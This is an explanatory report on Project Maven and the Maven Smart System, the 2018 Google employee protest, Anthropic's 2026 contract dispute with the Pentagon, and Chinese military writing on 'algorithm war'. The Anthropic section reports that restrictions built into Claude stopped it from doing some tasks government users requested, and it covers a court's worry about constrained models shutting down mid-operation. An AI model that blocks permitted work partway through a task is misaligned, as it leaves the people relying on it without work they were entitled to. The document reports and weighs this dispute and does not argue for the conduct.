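# Algorithmic warfare: Project Maven and Chinese writing on "algorithm war"

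## Project Maven: why the Pentagon built it and how it works

Algorithmic warfare is the use of software, mainly machine learning, to find targets, combine data and speed up decisions in war. The term comes from the US Department of Defense, which set up an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, usually called Project Maven, in April 2017 to build software that could pick out objects in drone video. That work led to the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that puts sensor data, detected targets and strike options on one map.

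In machine learning, a person supplies examples and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match them, so nobody has to write the rules by hand as in ordinary programming. For images, the program is usually a neural network, a large stack of simple calculations whose numerical settings start out more or less arbitrary. The network takes in a picture and outputs a guess, such as "truck" with a box around part of the frame. The training procedure compares the guess with a human's label and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network can draw boxes around trucks in pictures nobody has labelled. Each box comes with a score, and the operators choose how high a score must be before the box appears on screen. Setting a lower minimum score displays more real trucks but also more things mistaken for trucks.

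The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat more generally as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. The side that completes the cycle faster is supposed to gain the initiative, because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. Most arguments for military AI rely on some version of this claim.

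A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, intervening if necessary. The Maven Smart System is a decision support system, so it recommends or ranks options and a human formally decides. This counts as having a human in the loop, however briefly that person reviews the options.

### The case for Maven in 2017

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, established Project Maven on 26 April 2017 by signing the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017). He first argued that the department had to integrate AI better "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He wrote that numerous studies had made this clear, but named none. The department also held an enormous amount of data, which he wanted the team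 to turn into usable intelligence "at speed". Its first task was to process video from tactical and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), using software to "augment or automate" the work of watching footage, interpreting it and passing on the results.

The Pentagon had more drone footage than its analysts could review. In an early account for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Allen (2017) described drones that each produced many terabytes a day, of which a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction. Much of the job was counting cars and people and typing the totals into PowerPoint or Excel. Most of the footage disappeared without anyone looking at it, although the department had been hiring analysts as fast as it could for years. Precise public figures are lacking, so *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*,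 an explainer Allen co-wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a commercial comparison. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

Work's argument about rivals is harder to assess. Maven's first task did little to test it because ISIS could not match the United States in machine learning. According to Allen, outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow, data-heavy problem in which lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, called it a pathfinder and a spark for the rest of the department. Even complete success with drone video would not show whether better algorithms would give an edge over a capable enemy.

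### Labels, detectors and 90-day sprints

Work told the team to organise data labelling, find the computing power, and put algorithms into existing military programmes in "90-day sprints".

Labelling the footage was the first step and took the most work. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, explained the process in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, a report on a 2017 technology conference. Government analysts and engineers sorted and cleaned the footage, and a commercial firm provided labelling services on classified and unclassified networks. Allen reported that by December people had labelled more than 150,000 images one at a time, and that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. It needed that many because the same truck looks different when the altitude, angle or resolution changes, or when other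 trucks surround it.

The team then trained detectors for 38 classes of object, which Cukor described as the kinds the department most needed to find in the fight against ISIS. He put an algorithm at about 75 lines of Python inside a larger container of software and hardware, which suggests that much of the capability lay in the data and the training. The department's existing cloud infrastructure was practically useless for this computation, so the team built its own clusters of graphics processors, chips that perform many simple calculations at once.

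In a traditional Pentagon purchase, different organisations handle requirements, development, production and deployment one after another, over several years. Maven ran its stages in parallel. Analysts who knew the ISIS footage tried early versions of the software before the labelled data set was finished, and told the developers when their approach was wrong. Maven's six founding members were not experts in AI or even in computer science, so they relied heavily on commercial partners, including Google, which withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested.

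In early December 2017, a little over six months after the project received its funding, intelligence analysts began using the first algorithms on real drone missions against ISIS. The project had cost about $70 million. Allen called the success "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from users. But he was writing within weeks of the first deployment, and he gave no rates of missed objects or false alarms. He also did not report progress toward Cukor's goal of having one analyst do two or three times as much work. His account does establish that the Pentagon got a neural network into a war zone very quickly by its own standards.

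### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Palantir became the project's main industry partner soon after Google left. The army was largely responsible for changing the software's purpose, and the best account of this change is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Cukor wanted to use AI to tie intelligence more closely to operations, which act on what intelligence finds. He found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, and particularly in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman. The corps developed the system through a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets. Each 90-day development cycle lined up with an exercise, so the developers found out quickly whether a new version worked. In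 one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it across different conditions. At least 21 companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70. General Erik Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress more by the efficiency of targeting than by software milestones.

Probasco thinks the achievement was perhaps more organisational than technical. Her evidence comes mostly from interviews with people who built, sponsored or used the system, so it is more reliable on how the system came about than on how well it performs.

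News reports often use "Maven" for both Project Maven and the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is the wider programme and includes the computer-vision models that recognise objects automatically. The Maven Smart System is a platform that takes in the models' output along with many other feeds. From 2022, two organisations divided most of the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery, produced the vision models, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and ran its text functions.

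### One target, from sensor to damage assessment

The Pentagon demonstrated Maven publicly in March 2026. That demonstration and the accounts by CSIS and Probasco show roughly how the military would use the system against, for example, a missile launcher parked beside a road.

The launcher may first appear in several data feeds, such as a drone's video, a radar satellite's image and an intercepted signal. The Maven Smart System combines these feeds on one map. CSIS, citing the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had 179 data sources connected in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Before the system existed, analysts went from terminal to terminal and sometimes worked from printouts. Cukor later estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent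 analysing it.

A vision model then picks the launcher out of the video, and a yellow box appears around it. An analyst reviews the label and can pull up other sensors' views of the same spot without leaving the map. If the analyst accepts the label, a few clicks turn the box into a formal detection and move it into a workflow. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describing this step as "Left click, right click, left click" in the demonstration.

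The next step is to decide whether to strike the launcher, and with what. In the exercises Probasco describes, participants narrow the candidates to lawful, valid targets and rank them by priority before assigning any to a firing unit. The map also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons within reach, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. Once the user picks one, the software sends the request up the chain of command for approval, and the order goes out from the same system. Afterwards, the same feeds show what the strike did, and the system stores the damage assessment.

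Stanley said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right" between them. Bringing that work together accounts for a large part of the gain, and much of that has little to do with machine learning. CSIS lists three problems that the system addresses: too few analysts for the data, sensors with incompatible formats, and a gap between finding a target and assigning a weapon. Only the first is mainly a job for a trained detector, since the other two are mostly a matter of connecting systems and making their data compatible. Crediting the speed of American targeting to superior algorithms requires separating the effect of machine learning from that of systems integration, which public accounts mostly don't do.

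The presenters also had an interest in making the demonstration look smooth. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop it was an "extended Palantir commercial" and complained that viewers had concluded, wrongly in the official's view, that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

In his best-known remark, Cukor told the 2017 conference that AI "will not be selecting a target [in combat] … any time soon" and would complement the human operator (bracket and ellipsis in the Pentagon's report). This was accurate about the software he was about to field, which drew boxes on video so that people could stop counting cars, but it left out a good deal about the project's direction. Probasco found that Cukor had drafted two operating concepts on connecting intelligence with operations before he arrived at the Pentagon. By 2024 the system was helping soldiers to "identify and choose military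 targets", in her words.

Read strictly, the remark still holds for the system as publicly described, because people validate detections and order strikes. It holds less well on a looser reading, because when thousands of objects are in view, the detector's output largely determines which of them a human ever considers, and that is a good part of selecting a target.

### What large language models add

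The vision models label things in pictures. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary sentences, let users query the results. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that the language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. They can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

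Palantir supplies this through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to company documentation that CSIS reviewed, one tool lets users analyze documents they upload, another provides assistants with access to a command's own data, and a third lets people build functions without writing code. Before the United States shares intelligence with an ally, someone has to check the disclosure rules, and the system now includes a library of those policies that a language model can search. The underlying model has been Anthropic's Claude, but a contract dispute in 2026 threw its future in the system into doubt.

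An anonymous official at the geospatial agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting became fifty times faster. The claim rests on this one official, whose agency helped run the programme, and no published measurement supports it. Much of the other evidence comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations. The company's best-known demonstration, from 2023, showed a hypothetical scenario and features that were still planned.

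Even so, the change in what the software does seems important. Drawing a box around a truck helps with observing, the first step of Boyd's loop, while summarizing what the enemy intends and suggesting responses helps with the next two steps, orienting and deciding. Such a summary is also harder to check. An analyst can see from the picture that the "truck" is a bus, but checking a pattern drawn from thousands of detections could mean redoing the work the software was meant to save.

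### Users, money and official status

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the plan was for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run US operations by region or function. By May 2025 the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had pushed up demand. Palantir has claimed that the number doubles every six months. Growth at that rate from May 2025 would give about 50,000 users in January 2026, very close to Mazol's figure, and about 125,000 in September.

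All the combatant commands now use the system, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgeting. NATO has its own version, which on 22 June reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability.

In May 2025, the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Some outlets have misplaced the decimal point and printed $13 billion. The ceiling is the most the government may order, not the amount it has spent. The budget request for fiscal 2027 suggests that the ceiling may not last. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) puts the request at more than $1.5 billion for wider access to the system, which is more than the contract allows through 2029.

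On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the department's five-year plan. Feinberg argued that the status would bring stable funding, rigorous testing and clear accountability. He also moved oversight from the geospatial agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office. The agency's own part of Maven had already become a program of record in 2023, according to a Palantir press release.

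Opinions on the order differed. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco said that formal status would push the armed services to take on training and maintenance. But she said Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and the new status might stifle that growth. A former senior defense official worried that relying on Palantir's product as the military's main command platform "would lock them in for a decade".

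It is unclear whether the change took effect on time. In August a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", and on 22 September Harper still described the transition as something Feinberg had directed. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), written eight weeks after the deadline, also mentioned the directive but did not report its completion. These reports don't establish that the deadline was missed, and Feinberg had allowed for delay by letting the research and engineering office adjust the timetable if a step threatened delivery to users.

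Adoption has continued regardless. On 1 October a new licence opened the system to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, and some 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In November the Coast Guard included the system in its modernisation plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

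The office in charge has become less transparent. It is now called the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and its website lists only two officials. Colonel Molly Solsbury became the system's program director over the summer, but by late November an anonymous source had told Vincent that she no longer held the job. The Pentagon would not say who did.

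## The Google protest and the argument over who should build military AI

Google's part in Project Maven became public in March 2018, when the technology site Gizmodo reported it. The company was supplying the Pentagon with programming kits for TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, according to Engadget's *Google employees petition CEO to drop out of Pentagon AI project*. At least some employees already knew, since Gizmodo's sources described colleagues as outraged that the government would use the software to improve drone operations. Staff raised it at a companywide meeting, where Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the deal.

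Accounts differ on how much Google did. 9to5Google's *Googler petition asks Sundar Pichai to end AI project involving military drones* describes Google's contribution as open-source object-recognition software that its cloud customers could already get. The protesting employees called Maven a "customised AI surveillance engine". *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, written by academics and published by ICRAC, a campaign group against autonomous weapons, says Google was also contributing engineering expertise. Helping the Pentagon adapt software to drone footage is much greater participation than letting it use software that anyone can download. Analysts and developers worked closely together on Maven, which fits the academics' description better but doesn't establish what Google's own engineers did.

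### The letter and the withdrawal

The employees' letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." It asked him to cancel Project Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to the text printed by IT-Online (2018). More than 3,100 people had signed when The New York Times first reported the letter in early April. A company spokesman said most of them had signed before Google had a chance to explain the project, according to the excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. Even if that was true, the protest continued, and the number of signatures had passed 4,000 by June, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*.

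Some employees resigned in May. Gizmodo, which also broke this story, put the number at "about a dozen", and the teaching site Software Ethics Casebook repeats that figure. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens". Gizmodo's figure is probably safer to use, since other outlets were relying on its reporting.

In early June Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract. This was less than the employees had asked for, because the company let the existing work finish instead of cancelling it. On 7 June Pichai published Google's *AI Principles*, which included a list of applications that the company would not pursue. The pledge on weapons covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.

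This wording might not have ruled out Maven. The principal purpose of a program that draws boxes around trucks is observation, and whether it directly facilitates injury depends on how many human decisions come between the box and the missile. BetaNews' *Google says it will continue to work with the military on AI* (2018) reported that Pichai also said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. He did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. The employees had wanted Google to promise never to build warfare technology, but they got a narrower promise that Google would interpret for itself and could withdraw.

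### The protesters' arguments and the replies

The argument that Google should stay out of the business of war is mostly about complicity. The employees wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." The academics added that companies like Google hold personal data from people all over the world and should therefore be wary of allying with one country's military.

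A common reply is that a rival will build the technology anyway. This was plausible of rival companies in 2018, when, according to the academics, Microsoft and Amazon already had similar contracts, and Palantir soon took over Google's work. The reply answers anyone who hoped that Google's departure would stop Maven, but not someone who simply didn't want to take part, because a person can refuse to do something without believing that the refusal will prevent it. Robert Work made the same argument about rival countries in his 2017 memo founding the project, and its strength there depends on whether better algorithms win wars.

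Google also called its work on Maven "non-offensive". The protesters doubted that the distinction between analysing images and attacking people would last. ICRAC's signatories tied the project to signature strikes, in which the military targets people for patterns of behaviour seen from a distance rather than for anything they are known to have done. They also predicted that commanders who came to trust the detectors would be tempted to weaken or remove human review. The signatories, who numbered 1,179 by late June, included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a senior imagery analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency.

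Defenders of the technology can answer that better identification may spare civilians, since a drone crew that can tell a bus from an army truck is less likely to hit the bus. The academics had anticipated this argument and wrote that the problems with such strikes "cannot be reduced to the accuracy of image analysis algorithms". A detector can find every adult man in a frame without error and still not show which of them are fighters. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, so the question is how many wrongful deaths come from misread images and how many from bad rules about whom to strike.

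The prediction that image analysis would be used for targeting came true. CSIS reports that the United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. The prediction about human review has come true in part at most, since people officially still make the final decision. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is relevant to whether the software spares civilians, but a proper answer would require error rates for targeting with and without the software.

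The employees also warned that Maven would "irreparably damage" Google's image (The Washington Times, 2018). The academics had a similar worry, that Google might one day combine the email, photographs and calendars people entrust to it with military surveillance. This was a weak objection to Maven itself, because the project used footage from military drones and the academics wrote only of a "possible integration" with users' data. Google left Maven, so the employees' prediction about what staying would do to its image was never fairly tested.

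The protest also raised the question of who should decide whether a company builds military AI. Google had long encouraged its employees to speak out on company matters, and the academics complained that it had entered military work without any public debate. The standard reply is that elected governments should decide what a military needs, and that a few thousand engineers have no mandate to overrule them. But a government's right to choose what it buys doesn't oblige any particular person to make it. This disagreement is about authority, so later events can't settle it. It returned more sharply in 2026, when a company accepted military work and tried to set limits on it.

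### What the protest changed

The protest had little lasting effect on the Pentagon, where Palantir soon took Google's place, but it affected Google for longer. The weapons pledge that employees had won stood for more than six years, until the company's management dropped it in February 2025. By 2026 Google had agreed to provide its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, as had OpenAI and SpaceX.

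### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic, whose model Claude powered the language functions in the Maven Smart System, did not object to military work itself. It was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. The Pentagon expanded the relationship with a contract in July 2025. But Anthropic's terms still barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

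The dates of the breakdown come from a federal appeals court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department's chief information officer gave its offices up to 180 days to remove the company's products.

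The Pentagon's main argument, in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), was that it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by limiting the military's lawful use of an important tool. Amodei answered that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. The company also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

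The Pentagon had some evidence for its worry. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, according to the court's opinion as reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. A commander has good reason not to depend on software that may block a task halfway through an operation. That is a reason to buy a different model, but treating the supplier as a security risk requires a further argument.

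Anthropic's case is strongest on surveillance. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon can already collect large amounts of information about people, from social media posts to concealed carry permits, and that the law on mass surveillance does not account for AI. Software that can combine all of this information makes the same legal powers far more intrusive, so "any lawful use" is a looser limit than it sounds. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that Congress should change the law, rather than a supplier doing so by contract.

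Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to deploy its models on classified networks. It had at first accepted the demand for unrestricted use, but added limits on surveillance after a public and internal backlash, according to Scientific American. Employee pressure could evidently still change the terms of a military contract in 2026, though it did not stop OpenAI from taking one. If the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's limits, it is harder to see why it could not accept similar ones from Anthropic, unless the wording or the power to enforce them differed in some important way.

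### The courts and the software

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the two cases have so far gone in opposite directions. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, as Popular AI (2026) explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. But the government could not use powers outside the contract to punish the company for refusing its terms.

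On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He also thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work that the department considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found no retaliation because it thought the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term, not the company's opinions. It left the president and the defense secretary to balance the risks, a position close to the one Maven's defenders took in reply to Google's employees.

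On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyers argued the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, though so few cases support the prediction only weakly.

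A win for Anthropic would probably not affect Maven soon. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the military was still using Claude in its operations in Iran, and that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected to need more than a month just to begin the switch. The department had relied on a single language model, and connecting another to classified systems took time.

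On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the work in Maven had moved to other models "months ago" and that the transition across all classified systems was about 90 percent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180-day limit had passed eight days earlier, so the department seems to have missed its own deadline. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

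Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, faster than either. Both men had an interest in making the switch look painless, and neither gave measurements. Still, Maven kept growing both times the Pentagon replaced one of its major AI suppliers.

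## What Chinese military writers mean by "algorithm war"

Chinese military writers have their own term, 算法战 (suanfa zhan, or "algorithm war"), which is close to the Pentagon's "algorithmic warfare." Some of them claim that the side with the better algorithms will win. That is a stronger claim than Robert Work's argument for Project Maven, which was that the United States had to stay ahead of capable rivals.

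Related terms refer to different things. *认知域作战主要样式演进与发展趋势* (Chen Changxiao, Li Hao and colleagues, 2024), a study from an air force academy in Wuhan, uses "algorithmic cognitive warfare" for a form of propaganda on social media. The algorithm war that resembles Maven involves finding targets, deciding what to do about them and striking.

### Three stages of war

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, divides modern war into stages. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study of 52 Chinese articles for the American research organisation CNA, describes the sequence. In mechanized war, which dominated much of the 20th century, machines replaced human strength, and armies competed on the range, mobility and firepower of platforms such as ships, tanks and aircraft. In informatized war, from the 1990s, networks connected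 those platforms, and the advantage went to the side that could collect information and deny it to the enemy. In intelligentized war (智能化战争), AI takes over work that people used to do with information systems.

Chinese writers disagree about how far the third stage has come. In 2019, a contributor to PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Party's Central Military Commission, wrote that a new form of war exists only when equipment, organisation and ways of fighting have all changed. By that test, the world was still moving into an advanced stage of informatized war, with growing signs of intelligence. The government's defence white paper, published a month later, was about as cautious. According to NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, the white paper noted the first signs of intelligentized war.

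Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, doubted that AI would bring a separate stage of warfare. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), they described current AI as a tool for processing data. They expected it to make networked forces faster, cheaper and less centralised, which would produce a better kind of informatized war. They also thought it would leave nuclear deterrence intact.

### Why better algorithms would win

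The argument starts with data. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) wrote that fighting is, to some extent, fighting over data, because data describe the battlefield, guide strikes and drive decisions. Another, in PLA Daily (2020), contrasted informatized war, which has a "human in the loop", with intelligentized war, which has "data in the loop". That passage is mostly about reconnaissance rather than removing the person who approves a strike. The writer wanted machines to do the sorting and recognising while people assist, which is much like Maven's first job.

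Data are useless without the computing power to process them in time, and algorithms turn the processed data into a judgement. One writer quoted by Pollpeter and Kerrigan equates algorithms with intelligence, computing power with speed and data with resources. Of the 52 articles, 31 discussed at least one of the three. Several writers call algorithms the core of AI, though it isn't obvious why algorithms should matter more than data or computing power. The writers may be assuming, without saying so, that two advanced militaries will have similar sensors and computers, which would leave algorithms as the main difference between them.

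Ma Jing, Liu Peng and colleagues (2024), in *杀伤链视角下算法战制胜机理分析* ("Analysis of the winning mechanism of algorithm war from the perspective of the kill chain"), break the kill chain into six links. The usual American version also has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. If software shortens every link, the side with better software closes the chain first and strikes before the enemy can move or shoot. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) applied similar reasoning to precision strikes, in which image recognition and machine learning sort the sensor feeds and predict where a target will go. The contributor's example was the hunt for Osama bin Laden, claiming that the Americans traced him in 2011 through big-data analysis. It is a poor example, since most public accounts credit the years the CIA spent identifying and following his courier.

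Li Shihua and two co-authors, also in PLA Daily (2021), quantified the trend by the length of the OODA loop, which they gave as about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, they wrote, drones could find and strike a target almost at once. The article gives no source for these figures, and a three-day cycle and a single drone strike are probably not measures of the same thing. Even if the figures are right, better algorithms of Maven's kind can't explain the fall from three days to ten minutes, which was complete by 2003, about a decade before neural networks became good at recognising objects.

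In the last step, the contest between rival systems becomes a contest between rival algorithms. Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the PLA's National Defense University, made this argument in two articles in early 2019 and called the contest an "algorithm game" (算法博弈, suanfa boyi). *Boyi* means a strategic game, as in game theory. In The Washington Times (2019)'s translation, Li wrote that war had evolved from storming castles to "intense contests in the domain of high intelligence". Li and another writer expected the side with the algorithmic advantage to predict the battlefield faster and more accurately, and perhaps to win without fighting. Wang and Dotson (2019), in *算法博弈對共軍戰爭控制之影響*, connect the idea to "war control", the PLA's thinking about how to manage a conflict and prevent unwanted escalation. According to CCAS's *CHINA-PLA*, an Indian digest of their analysis, Li had in mind conflict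 between first-rank militaries, so a war against a much weaker opponent would do little to test his argument.

If algorithms decide wars, each side has good reason to attack the other's algorithms. Li Shihua and co-authors expected militaries to mislead algorithms with false data and to develop methods for countering them directly. The writer who described fighting as a contest over data cited the Normandy landings as a warning. The Allies sent two reconnaissance planes over Calais for every one over Normandy, and kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped. The Germans had plenty of data, but it misled them. A more sophisticated algorithm trained to infer the landing site from the weight of bombing might have produced the same wrong answer with higher confidence.

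Pollpeter and Kerrigan attribute the idea that war will be a contest between algorithms only to "some" writers, citing four articles, including one of Li's. They cite the same article by Li for the view that machines cannot replace human ingenuity. Most of the writers in their sample expected people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, and several drew on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. Only a minority thought machines would eventually replace humans completely. The belief that people decide wars is hard to reconcile with the belief that algorithms do. One way to reconcile them is to say that people write the algorithms, and some of the writers do point out that intelligent weapons still need human designers.

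Ma and colleagues are more practical. They acknowledge that decision-making algorithms are hard to train and apply, and propose a framework for doing so link by link. A vision model can learn from a million labelled pictures of trucks, but there is no comparable dataset of wars for training a decision-making algorithm. They work at a shipbuilding research institute and a Beijing technology company. Their paper is an engineering proposal and offers little evidence of how PLA units intend to fight.

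### Lessons from the Pentagon and from Go

Kania (2017) gave an early and detailed account of this thinking in English in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kania used open Chinese-language sources, including official plans, military newspapers, academic articles and patents, and also spoke with PLA academics. These sources can show what Chinese officers and engineers were discussing and some of what they were researching, but they leave out anything secret and, as Kania acknowledged, can't show how well the systems worked.

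Much of what the PLA discussed came from the United States. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, the Pentagon strategy of using AI and autonomy to preserve America's military lead, which Work had promoted before he founded Maven. They also studied Deep Green, a research programme of the mid-2000s meant to generate and test courses of action for a commander. They adopted Boyd's OODA loop and the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

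The borrowing has limits, though, because Chinese military interest in AI predates Maven. Kania mentions a Chinese professor, Pang Hongliang, who published a book on intelligentized warfare in the early 2000s, and the PLA's official dictionary had an entry for "artificial intelligence weapon" by 2011. The term 算法战 may be a translation of the name that Work gave Maven's team in April 2017. The earliest of CNA's four articles on a contest between algorithms appeared that November, which is consistent with a translation but doesn't establish where the term came from.

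In spring 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. This impressed the PLA more than any other event, and the PLA held high-level seminars on what it meant for command. Influential strategists concluded that AI could handle the kind of analysis and strategy that war requires. One commentary likened the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander.

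War differs from Go, in which both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can easily play millions of practice games. An AI that learned war by playing against itself would be learning from simulations. Some Chinese officers evidently saw the problem. In a 2020 article on military simulations, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang warned that chance plays such a large part in war that simulations are unsuited to predicting results.

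The "singularity" in Kania's title is the point at which combat moves too fast for human thought. Commanders would then have to supervise rather than approve each action, while machines did most of the fighting. Kania attributes the idea to "certain PLA thinkers", but the notes for this passage lead to a single 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Kania also thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy early, partly because its commanders like to keep control themselves.

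Kania says in *Battlefield Singularity* that the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy and that its officers probably disagreed with one another, though readers sometimes treat the report as a description of Chinese doctrine. The report has almost nothing on algorithmic warfare by that name. The phrase appears in a list of questions for future research, where Kania asks what would become obsolete if AI led to "intelligentized or algorithmic warfare", and in a note giving the title of Work's memo. The report is not evidence that the PLA had adopted a theory of algorithm war by 2017.

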